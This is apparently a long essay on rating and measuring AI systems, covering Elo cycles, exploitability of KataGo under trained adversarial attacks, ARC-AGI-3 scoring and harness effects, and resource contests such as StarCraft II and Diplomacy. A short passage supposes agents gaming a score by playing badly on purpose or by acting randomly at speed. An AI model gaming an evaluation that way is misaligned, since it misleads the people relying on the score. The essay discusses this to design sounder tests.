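Here $r_i$ is player *i*'s average lead over the whole pool, which is roughly its Elo rating. The difference $r_i - r_j$ is the transitive part, and the remainder, $c_{ij}$, is the cyclic part. In the example with three players, each player leads one opponent by 382 points and trails the other by 382, so the averages are zero and the results are entirely cyclic. Elo can fit the results exactly only if, for every three players A, B and C, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A add up to zero. In the example, they add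 up to 1,145.

According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the cyclic part for *m* players can contain (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 independent numbers. For ten players that is 36, compared with nine independent rating differences.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among early Go programs. AlphaGo version A beat version B in 70% of games, B beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat A in 60%. The researchers fitted Elo ratings to these three programs and five more versions of AlphaGo, but the ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating, with two extra numbers per player to represent cyclic results, predicted all three favourites correctly. The extended rating is useful for prediction, but it doesn't place programs on the single scale that a forecaster wanted.

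A large remainder doesn't prove that there is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 76% of the time, the results give a consistent order of A, B, C. But from the first two results, Elo predicts that A will beat C 91% of the time, so the sum in the test above is 200 instead of zero. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often transitive but not additive in this way, and criticises the split for forcing the transitive part to be an Elo score.

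### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common at middle levels of play. If cycles were equally common at every level, relative measures would have a serious problem. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height for strength and width for the amount of cycling at that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and widest in the middle. It narrows again towards the best play, where differences in style matter less and skill decides more games.

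Part of the argument is a proof that extremely long cycles exist. In Go, each player could use the order in which it fills its own half of the board to announce which strategy it is following. Both would then check a table fixed in advance, and the listed loser would resign. Such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies long. Nobody would play like this, and the proof shows only that there is an enormous amount of cycling somewhere below the best play, not what shape the top has.

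The evidence for the spinning-top shape is experimental. The researchers made about 1,000 computer players for each of eight small games. Some players searched deeply, some barely searched at all, and some tried to lose. The games were Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, Hex on 3 × 3, Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4, Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and a version of noughts and crosses in which making a line loses. A ninth data set came from the results of 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. All nine data sets showed the shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found it in chess too, treating each band of Elo ratings as one strategy.

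If this holds, it will help in rating very advanced systems, because they should fall more and more into a single order as they approach perfect play. But KataGo is hard to reconcile with the theory. In the simplest version, strategies lie in layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it. KataGo beats an amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so all three would have to be in the same layer. Wang and colleagues say their result conflicts with the prediction that highly capable Go players are mostly transitive.

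There are two ways to reconcile them. The first is that the experiments used tiny boards, with no room for KataGo's large rings, and most of the players came from general search methods rather than a deliberate attempt to beat one particular opponent. AlphaStar's training did include agents built to exploit others, but Czarnecki and colleagues warn that those results describe AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II. The second is that KataGo may still be far from perfect play, near which the theory says cycles shrink, since a program can be better than every human without being close to perfect.

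Not every game has this shape either. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and each tries to win more battlefields than the other. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so strong players have to be unpredictable, and the researchers found that cycling increases with strength. Contests over resources may well resemble Blotto more than Go, at least when the sides commit themselves in secret.

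### Weighting opponents by equilibrium

Nash averaging, an alternative to Elo, keeps the table of results but changes how much each opponent counts. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine two managers who each choose the probability of fielding each player in the pool, aiming for the larger expected rating lead. At the equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their probabilities. A player's score, its Nash average, is its average lead against an opponent drawn with the equilibrium probabilities.

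If one player beats all the others, the team consists of that player alone. In the cycle of A, B and C, each gets a third of the weight and all three score zero. When a second copy of C enters, the two copies share C's third and every score stays at zero, so this method avoids the mistake that Elo makes. (Several equilibria can exist, in which case the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly.)

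Standard software can easily compute the equilibrium, but the data is harder to get because the method needs a result for every pair of programs. The 2,782 programs on CCRL's blitz list would make about 3.9 million pairs, nearly twice the number of games behind that list, and one game per pair would be far too few. *On the Limitations of Elo* notes that when a contest has more than two sides, or one side's gain is not the other's loss, computing an equilibrium belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists consider intractable.

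In a pool of KataGo, one amateur and the attacker, all three would tie with a score of zero because their wins form a cycle. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, the human player tied for first place, although several agents had better average scores. They took this as a sign that the set contained too many games that suited the machines. Small changes in strength can also shift the weights abruptly. In one of their examples, a tiny improvement raises the best player's share of the weight from half to all.

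### Exploitability

The other alternative ignores the pool and asks how badly a player does against the best possible opponent:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the share of games that opponent $\pi'$ wins against player $\pi$, and $v$ is the share that perfect play guarantees, which is one half if the players alternate colours and there are no draws. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. Unlike Elo, the scale therefore has a fixed endpoint that doesn't depend on humans or on a pool of players.

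Nobody can compute exact exploitability for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. An attack gives only a lower bound. Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits in 2022 was at least 0.973 − 0.5 = 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. Finding this bound took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor), about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

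A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round KataGo stalled at a 4% win rate when the program had 4,096 visits, but another won 42% of its games when the program had sixteen times as much search. Testing only the first would have made the program look nearly secure. Attacks that need less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that, without training an attacker, looks for situations in which an agent plays badly, but it still gives only a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability.

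A deeper problem with ranking very strong systems by exploitability is that it would hardly separate good programs from bad ones if they always answer the same moves in the same way. If some sequence of moves leads such a program into a losing mistake, an opponent who knows the sequence can win every game. The true exploitability of nearly every imperfect program of this kind would therefore be close to the maximum.

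Programs differ in how hard it is to find a sequence of moves that beats them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring robustness partly by the computation needed to train a successful attacker. The ranking this gives depends on how much search the programs use. When the nine-round KataGo used little search, an attacker beat it after less training than the original attacker had needed against the undefended program. With more search, the nine-round version was harder to attack than the undefended one.

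### Overrated, or strong on average?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the simplest conclusion, that the programs were never as strong as people thought. Pelrine is about as good at Go as an international master is at chess, far from the best in the world. If he can reliably beat the strongest program, it seems odd to call that program better than every human. The program's mistakes also support this reading, because a player with a sound grasp of when a group is safe would not make them. KataGo loses its rings in positions that a novice could learn to handle in a few minutes, and it kept losing them after training on many examples.

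But the old ratings were accurate for the kind of game they came from, in which both players try to play good Go. KataGo is still far ahead of everyone in such games, and Pelrine would presumably lose to it without the ring attack.

More plausibly, average strength and worst-case strength are separate quantities, and Elo measures only the first. The patch against early passing is good evidence for this. Without search, the patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version, which made it about 30 Elo points weaker. Yet it won every game against an attacker that had beaten the unpatched version 99.9% of the time.

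Extra search improves both average and worst-case strength. The second attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo went from 4,096 visits to ten million. On this evidence, though, average strength is a poor guide to worst-case strength. A forecaster who needs to know whether a system can be beaten should ask for both its rating and the least effort known to be enough to beat it. For KataGo in 2022, the first person to try needed 2,223 GPU-days, while Pelrine needed much less effort because he only had to study the games.

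## Unfamiliar games as a test of general ability

KataGo became strong by playing against itself, and Stockfish through years of testing by volunteers. A rating achieved this way is weak evidence of how well the program would play a game it wasn't prepared for. Several researchers have therefore proposed testing systems on unfamiliar games.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a system's score at a task means little unless we know how much built-in knowledge and training data it had. With enough of either, developers can give a system any level of skill, and the score then doesn't show how well it copes with anything new. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. On Chollet's view, the first is far more intelligent, as long as its designers didn't build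 in the strategy. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to the system's prior knowledge and experience, and he gives more credit when the tasks are varied and unlike anything the system already knows.

Chess looked like a good test because nobody is born knowing it. A person who plays well must have learned it using a general ability, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. This inference fails for a chess engine, because the intelligence involved may have been its programmers'. Chollet thinks no single task could have demonstrated intelligence in a machine, unless the task was itself to learn a broad range of new skills. He therefore rejects AI researchers' frequent complaint that critics stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it.

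How a system acquired its skill matters a great deal to a forecaster who wants to know how it will handle work its developers never planned for. Chollet accepts that this doesn't matter to somebody who only wants the task done. For example, an attacker's skill is just as dangerous if it took ten million practice runs to acquire.

### Drawing games from a language

Eight years earlier, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a way to generate an almost unlimited supply of unfamiliar games. Their method uses a game description language, in which every valid string of symbols defines a game, and an interpreter that makes the game playable. The tester draws strings at random. The agent receives observations and sends moves as symbols. It isn't told the rules and has to learn from the rewards what counts as playing well.

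Short, fast games are more likely to come up. The complexity of a game $\mu$ is

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu),$$

where $l(\mu)$ is the length of its description and $\tau(\mu)$ is the expected computing time for one playthrough. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of description. The chance of drawing a game is proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the same form as the weights in the Legg-Hutter score. Unlike the complexity used there, this one is computable, because $l(\mu)$ is the length of the description at hand and nobody has to prove that it is the shortest.

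An agent's score is then its plain average over the set $\hat{E}$ of games drawn:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|} \sum_{\mu \in \hat{E}} V_{\mu,T}(\pi)$$

$V_{\mu,T}(\pi)$ is agent $\pi$'s result in game $\mu$ with a time budget $T$. The formula omits the weights of the Legg-Hutter score because the sampling already accounts for them. A game with twice the weight is drawn twice as often, so the plain average approaches the weighted one as the number of games grows. The tester can stop at any point and still have an estimate. Four times as many games would roughly halve the estimate's error.

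The time budget covers both learning and playing. The agent begins in a learning phase, where its rewards don't count, and decides when to switch permanently to an evaluation phase. The game then restarts, and the score is the average reward over the playthroughs the agent completes. Schaul and colleagues chose this design because the obvious alternatives are easy to exploit. If the score were the improvement between early and late attempts, an agent could raise it by playing badly on purpose at first. If it were reward per unit of computing time, an agent that made random moves extremely fast would do well.

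Some games need more time than others, and nobody knows in advance which ones. One solution is to give half the sampled games a short time limit, a quarter of them twice as long, an eighth four times as long, and so on. Each group then uses about the same total time, and a few games last long enough for slow learning to improve play.

The choice of language has a large effect on the result. In the language of Stanford University's General Game Playing Competition, a definition of noughts and crosses takes two pages, while in Ludi, a language made for board games, it takes six lines. Since every bit halves the weight, the same game would be common in one test and practically absent from the other. This is the old objection that program length depends on the programming language, and here it has practical consequences, because existing languages cover only a small part of the possible games.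 (The Stanford competition also hands agents the rules, which tests reasoning more than learning.)

Another objection is that most games drawn at random will be pointless. Schaul and colleagues reply that this hardly affects the ranking, because every agent fails the impossible games and every reasonable agent solves the trivial ones, so only the remaining games separate the agents. That is right as long as all agents play the same games, but the pointless games waste computation. If one game in a hundred separates two agents, the tester needs 100,000 games to get 1,000 useful ones. For very advanced systems, the proportion of useful games would keep falling, because they would solve more of the short games, which are sampled most often.

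### What a player sees in ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this kind uses hand-designed games. Chollet's 2019 paper included ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The third generation of ARC consists of games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use some or all of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The instructions to AI models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to submit a move. One game turns out to be a maze with guards and moving patrols. The grid changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

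Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine mechanics the player has already met. The designers assume only what they call core knowledge, such as that objects persist, collide and fall, or that some objects pursue goals. They exclude letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They also try to keep the games distinct, and regard two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

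ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration, tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" ones, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and use largely different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

### Counting moves against a human's

Solving a level isn't enough for a good score, because a system could get there by trying everything. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares the number of actions with a human's. Let $h$ be the human baseline for a level and $a$ the number of actions the system took. The level score is

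$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15 in a five-level game. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never solves the fifth scores 67%. A system that finishes all five with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%.

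ARC Prize tested ten members of the public on each game in San Francisco. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. When ARC Prize says that humans solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people finished every level of each game without having seen it before, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%, which is plausible because people who get stuck receive nothing for the levels they miss.

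A 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 allowed more trial and error than the full version. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), it ranked systems by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top system, a small neural network that learned by trial and reward, scored 12.58%. In the full version, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, by which point a level is worth at most 4%.

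### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

When the full version came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. In the unrevised launch scores, which the technology site Noqta listed about four months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. The change of leader means little when scores are this low. If each of the 55 games had five levels, finishing one tutorial at human speed would add 0.12 points, so 0.50% equals about four tutorials.

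The scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games. Instead, it found that models tend to either misunderstand a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. This may be why the scores rose so suddenly, since a test that mostly measures whether a system has grasped the rules gives few intermediate scores.

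Developers may also have achieved some of the improvement by training models on tasks like those in the test. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two generations of ARC, deliberately or not, because a laboratory can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Private games with new mechanics make such training harder, but they can't prevent a developer from training a model on thousands of games of the same general type. The score alone doesn't show how much of Astra's ability came from this practice, which Chollet's definition requires us to know.

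### One model, two scores

On the day ARC Prize published the 62.7% score, it also published a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same private games, but with a different harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only what the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

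OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one-sixth as much output.

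| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The adapter run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The harness may also explain why, in the standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Without hidden reasoning, it perhaps did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. This is a guess, but it would be strange for a little reasoning to make a model so much worse at games.

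The standard harness measures a mixture of learning ability and skill at leaving notes for oneself. Requiring the second seems unfair in a comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago. ARC Prize defends the standard score, arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should manage under these conditions and that a common interface allows fair comparisons between companies. But even a common interface may be unfair, since a model trained to rely on its hidden reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. Nobody can tell from the standard scores alone whether Opus 5 would still lead GPT-5.6 Sol if each had its own developer's memory features. Astra's 99.9% definitely should not be compared with Sol's 7.8%, though TNW admits to having printed that comparison itself.

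Adding memory to a harness gives the model fairly little outside help. Other harnesses contain strategies, and the people who wrote them deserve part of the credit for the score. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but in another it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that models can see the grid well enough, although success in one game seems weak evidence for that. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception rather than planning determines results on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results on the public games, one entry scored 95.3% with a harness into which ARC Prize had built as much human intelligence as it could. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5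 in its own harness.

### Familiar games, many opponents

Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, tests breadth differently. Its Game Arena, which opened in August 2025, has general-purpose language models play one another. In the first event, eight models played a chess knockout without access to a chess engine, and a model lost the game if it failed four times to name a legal move. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. In February 2026, Kaggle added poker, where players can't see each other's cards, and Werewolf, where they work out through conversation who is secretly on the other side.

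These games test bluffing and persuasion, which ARC-AGI-3 does not, and the opponents get stronger as the models do. But the models' training data includes a great deal about all three games, and a developer could train specifically for them, so Chollet's objection applies in full. Each game also has its own rating, so if one model is better at chess and another at Werewolf, their overall ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

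### Beyond the human player

With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 is saturated. Astra scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, and it scores lower at its maximum setting than at "high", so the remaining differences are probably noise. Stronger models keep appearing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a general index in November 2026. Because Astra, an earlier model, has already reached 99.9%, ARC-AGI-3 can show that such systems are worse than Astra, but hardly that they are better.

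Part of this ceiling comes from the decision to cap scores. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Without the cap, a system that needed half as many actions as the human baseline would score 400%. ARC Prize capped the scores so that a shortcut in one level could not distort the result, which makes sense for a test of whether AI has reached human level. For systems beyond that level, the raw action counts would be more informative. Even these would eventually stop being a good way to compare systems, because every level takes some minimum number of moves, and near that minimum a lucky first guess about the goal would matter as much as ability.

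The other part is harder to remove. Designers send a game back for revision if fewer than two of ten people can finish it, which discards the games most likely to separate superhuman systems. They could keep these games, since the software determines whether a player has won. Nobody would need to understand a winning strategy to verify it, and a recorded solution would prove that a win is possible. But it is less clear what the harder games would measure.

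Enlarging a game is the easiest way to make it harder, but a maze ten times as large would mainly show which system had more computing power. Once a system knows the rules of a deterministic game, it can win by searching through possible moves, and ARC-AGI-3 does not penalize computation inside the system. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own simulators, search algorithms and planners for individual games. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to avoid games that just scale up a single mechanic. Games generated from short descriptions have a similar weakness, because their rules may be quick to learn even when the strategy is complex.

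Searching efficiently can also take intelligence. KataGo needed a trained network because Go has too many lines of play to examine them all. A system that found equally good shortcuts in a game it first saw an hour ago would be showing something close to what Chollet means by intelligence. To measure that, a test would have to limit computation as well as actions. Schaul and colleagues limit computation with a time budget. ARC Prize only reports the cost, which was about $340 per game for Astra's best run, while a human tester received $13 to $18.

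The most promising version may be one that Schaul and colleagues mention only briefly, in which two agents learn a newly drawn game and then play each other under equal budgets. Neither could have practised that game, and no human standard would limit the result. The ratings could still contain cycles, as they do in Go, and draws would eventually become a problem in games simple enough to play perfectly. The games would also remain closed worlds with fixed rules, which is much the same reason ARC Prize gives for not calling Astra a general intelligence. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody has defined winning in advance.

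## Contests over territory and supplies: StarCraft II and Diplomacy

In a resource contest, agents compete for a limited stock of something useful, such as territory, supplies or money. The two best-studied examples are StarCraft II, a video game in which players mine minerals and gas to build armies, and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight for territory on a map of Europe. Both require more kinds of skill than chess or Go, but their results are harder to turn into a ranking, especially when more than two sides take part.

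### Why resources?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring an agent's power by how unlikely its achievements are. The method ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent has shown 10 bits of optimisation power, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This requires knowing what the agent wants and how to count the outcomes, and for most real agents nobody knows either. A commenter in the thread *How to measure optimisation power* calls the method "of little practical use".

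A resource contest comes closer than most tasks to meeting these conditions. All the players want more of the same thing, and anyone can see how much each one ends up with. The goal is also less arbitrary than in a board game, because money, land and energy help with almost any goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent that is good at acquiring them should be able to pursue many other ends. Winning usually takes planning, scouting, bluffing and deciding when to invest. Unlike an exam question, the contest stays difficult as AI improves, because the rivals improve too.

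*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that games like Diplomacy are built to reward strategic reasoning, whereas real-world power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because he is unusually good at planning. This is a strong objection to treating wealth or influence as a sign of intelligence. It applies less to a contest in which all players start equal and nobody has any authority, but such a contest also leaves out much of how people come to control resources.

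### Opponents as the source of difficulty

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) formalise the idea that a test should contain other agents. They object that the simple environments favoured by the Legg-Hutter score almost never contain another agent, and compare this to evaluating intelligence for life on Mars.

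Their alternative is the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It assigns a probability to each combination of a basic environment $\mu$ and a population of $m$ agents:

$$p_i(\mu, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m) = p_E(\mu) \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_i(\pi_j)$$

Here $p_E(\mu)$ favours simple environments, as in the Legg-Hutter score, and $q_i(\pi_j)$ is the probability of finding agent $\pi_j$ after $i$ steps of selection. At the start, the agents are mostly very simple programs. They interact, collect rewards between −1 and 1, and after each step an agent with average reward $R$ dies with probability

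$$d(R) = \delta\,\frac{1 - R}{2} + \varepsilon.$$

If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the highest possible reward dies 1% of the time and one with the lowest dies 51% of the time. New agents replace the dead ones. Every so often, a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, so agents that can cope with other agents and don't specialise in one setting are more likely to survive. As $i$ grows, the survivors are increasingly agents that do well among other survivors.

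Nobody can compute this distribution, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. As Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, a practical version is also circular, because the difficulty of a contest depends on the opponents' intelligence, which the test is supposed to measure. Choosing opponents at random would allow comparisons between two agents but wouldn't produce a universal scale.

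Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a series of tests. The first contains simple agents, and the best performers in each test become the opponents in the next. They say the process can continue far beyond human intelligence, because no stage needs a human. That seems right, but passing stage five only means doing well among agents that did well at stage four, so the scale is still relative. They also admit that a highly intelligent system might score worse than a less intelligent one at an early stage, but they expect it to be ranked correctly if it gets another chance later.

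### A small advantage, repeated

Suppose two players stake one unit each round, the winner takes both units, and they continue until one of them has nothing left. The better player wins each round with probability $p$. If it starts with $k$ of the $N$ units, its chance of ending up with all of them is

$$P = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}{1 - \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{N}}.$$

| Starting units (better player against worse) | Equal players (50% of rounds) | 51% of rounds | 52% of rounds |
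|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 100 against 100 | 50% | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| 10 against 190 | 5% | 33% | 55% |

If both players start with 100 units, one who wins 51% of rounds ends up with all the units 98% of the time. That player's Elo advantage is 7 points in a single round and 695 in the whole contest. When both sides start with the same number of units, the Elo lead over the whole contest is the lead per round multiplied by that number. A tester can therefore make the same difference in skill look small or large by changing how long the contest lasts.

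The magnification helps identify the better player. The contest takes about 4,800 rounds on average, and a fixed series of that length would put the better player ahead only about 92% of the time. The better player wins the contest more often than that because it ends early when one side is clearly winning and continues when the result is in doubt. Stockfish's developers use the same principle to decide when to stop their tests. But the result is a poor measure of how much better the winner is, since players that win 51% and 52% of rounds both win nearly every contest.

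Unequal starting resources can hide a difference in skill. With 10 units against 190, the 51% player loses two contests out of three, and someone who saw only the results would rate it 123 points below its weaker opponent. But a tester who sets the inequality deliberately can use it to measure skill. The 51% player has an even chance when it starts with about 17 of the 200 units, while the 52% player needs only about 9. Like material odds in chess, such a handicap restores some of the headroom that the plain contest lacks.

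### Skill and supplies in one formula

Real contests rarely have a fixed stake and a fixed chance per round. Economists use a contest success function, which gives each side's chance of winning as a function of what it puts in. The best-known form comes from Gordon Tullock's work of 1980 on lobbying. With a factor for skill added, it is

$$P_A = \frac{s_A x_A^{m}}{s_A x_A^{m} + s_B x_B^{m}},$$

where $x$ is the amount each side spends, $s$ is how effectively it uses what it spends, and $m$ sets how decisive extra spending is. If two equally skilled sides spend 2 and 1, and $m$ is 1, the first wins two times in three. If $m$ is 2, it wins four times in five.

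This formula is exactly the Elo formula if a side's rating is defined as $R = 400 \log_{10}(s\,x^{m})$. Doubling a side's spending then adds about $120m$ points to its rating. In chess, doubling computation adds roughly 50 points, which corresponds to an $m$ of about 0.4.

Skill and resources enter the formula only as a product, so the results of contests can't separate them. When $m$ is 1, a side with half the skill and twice the supplies has the same rating as its opponent. The tester has to know what resources each side used, or make the amounts equal. Yudkowsky has suggested a similar correction, dividing an agent's optimisation power by the resources it used. Accounting for resources is especially important with AI systems because developers can always buy more computation. Genewein and colleagues expect competition to encourage this. In their example, cyber-defence, cheaper AI would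 lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it.

### AlphaStar and the dispute over speed

A StarCraft II player starts with one base and a few workers. Each additional worker brings in more minerals later, but a player who spends too much on workers has no army when the enemy arrives. Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they must also spend some resources on scouting.

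DeepMind's AlphaStar learned first from nearly a million human games and then by playing in a league of its own agents. The main agents trained for all-round strength. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to beat the current main agents or to find weaknesses across the whole league. The league also kept frozen copies of old agents, and the main agents often played the ones they had trouble beating. This was meant to keep agents from forgetting how to beat an old strategy while learning to beat a new one. Such forgetting can lead to cycles like the one among Go programs. The league somewhat resembles the staged process that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had proposed, although it used a single game.

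In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. This version could view everything visible to its units at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around the map. A version that used the camera then lost a live game to Komincz.

AlphaStar's speed caused more argument. DeepMind said it averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. Critics replied that, despite this average, AlphaStar had bursts of well over 1,000 actions per minute during battles, and that many human actions are redundant clicks, while AlphaStar's were precise. In one game, it moved its units in and out of range on several fronts at once to defeat an army that should have had the advantage. These critics attributed AlphaStar's wins to its speed and considered its strategy unremarkable.

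DeepMind gave the final version of AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Playing anonymously on the public server, it reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. That is very strong, but Grandmaster league has room for 200 players in each region, so the ranking didn't show that AlphaStar was better than the best humans.

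The limits answered most of the criticism, though 22 precise actions presumably still accomplish more than 22 human ones. There is no particular reason to use a human speed limit when comparing systems beyond the human range. A contest without any limit might reward fast reactions above good decisions, and a very strict limit would make StarCraft II more like a turn-based game. Speed is another resource in the contest, so testers could run the same match under several limits to see whether the systems' ranking changes.

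### Programs written by language models

Today's language models are too slow to play StarCraft II move by move at full speed, but they can write programs that do. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave models a description of the game, access to its raw interface and an empty file. Each model experimented with no time limit and wrote a program. The program then played 16 games without the model's help, on maps and starting conditions the model hadn't seen.

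Huang and Xiao tested the programs against StarCraft II's built-in opponents, not human players. Against Elite, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat, Claude Opus 4.8's programs won no games, Claude Fable 5's won an average of 59%, and GPT-6 Astra's three programs won 12, 16 and 16 games. The highest level, Cheater: Insane, sees the whole map and collects resources faster than the rules allow. Fable 5's programs never beat it, while Astra's won 16, 5 and 12 of the 16 games each played.

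The cheating opponent works as a handicap, like the 190 units in the example. It separated two models that would both have beaten weaker opponents. But one of Astra's programs has already won every game at the top level. Testers could make the test harder by giving the opponent even more resources, if the built-in program is good enough to use them.

The results also show how much a ranking depends on practice. Astra's programs for the Elite opponent won at most one of six games against Cheater: Insane, whereas its best program for Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. The same model also received scores of 16, 5 and 12, so a single attempt is weak evidence about the model, because each score rates only the program it wrote in that attempt.

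### Cicero

Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players each control a European power and try to capture a majority of the map's 34 supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. Between moves, the players talk in private, then all reveal their orders at the same time. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that nothing the players promise is binding.

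In 2022, Meta entered its program Cicero in an anonymous online Diplomacy league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available points, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Like AlphaStar's ranking, this result was excellent but did not show that the program was better than the best humans.

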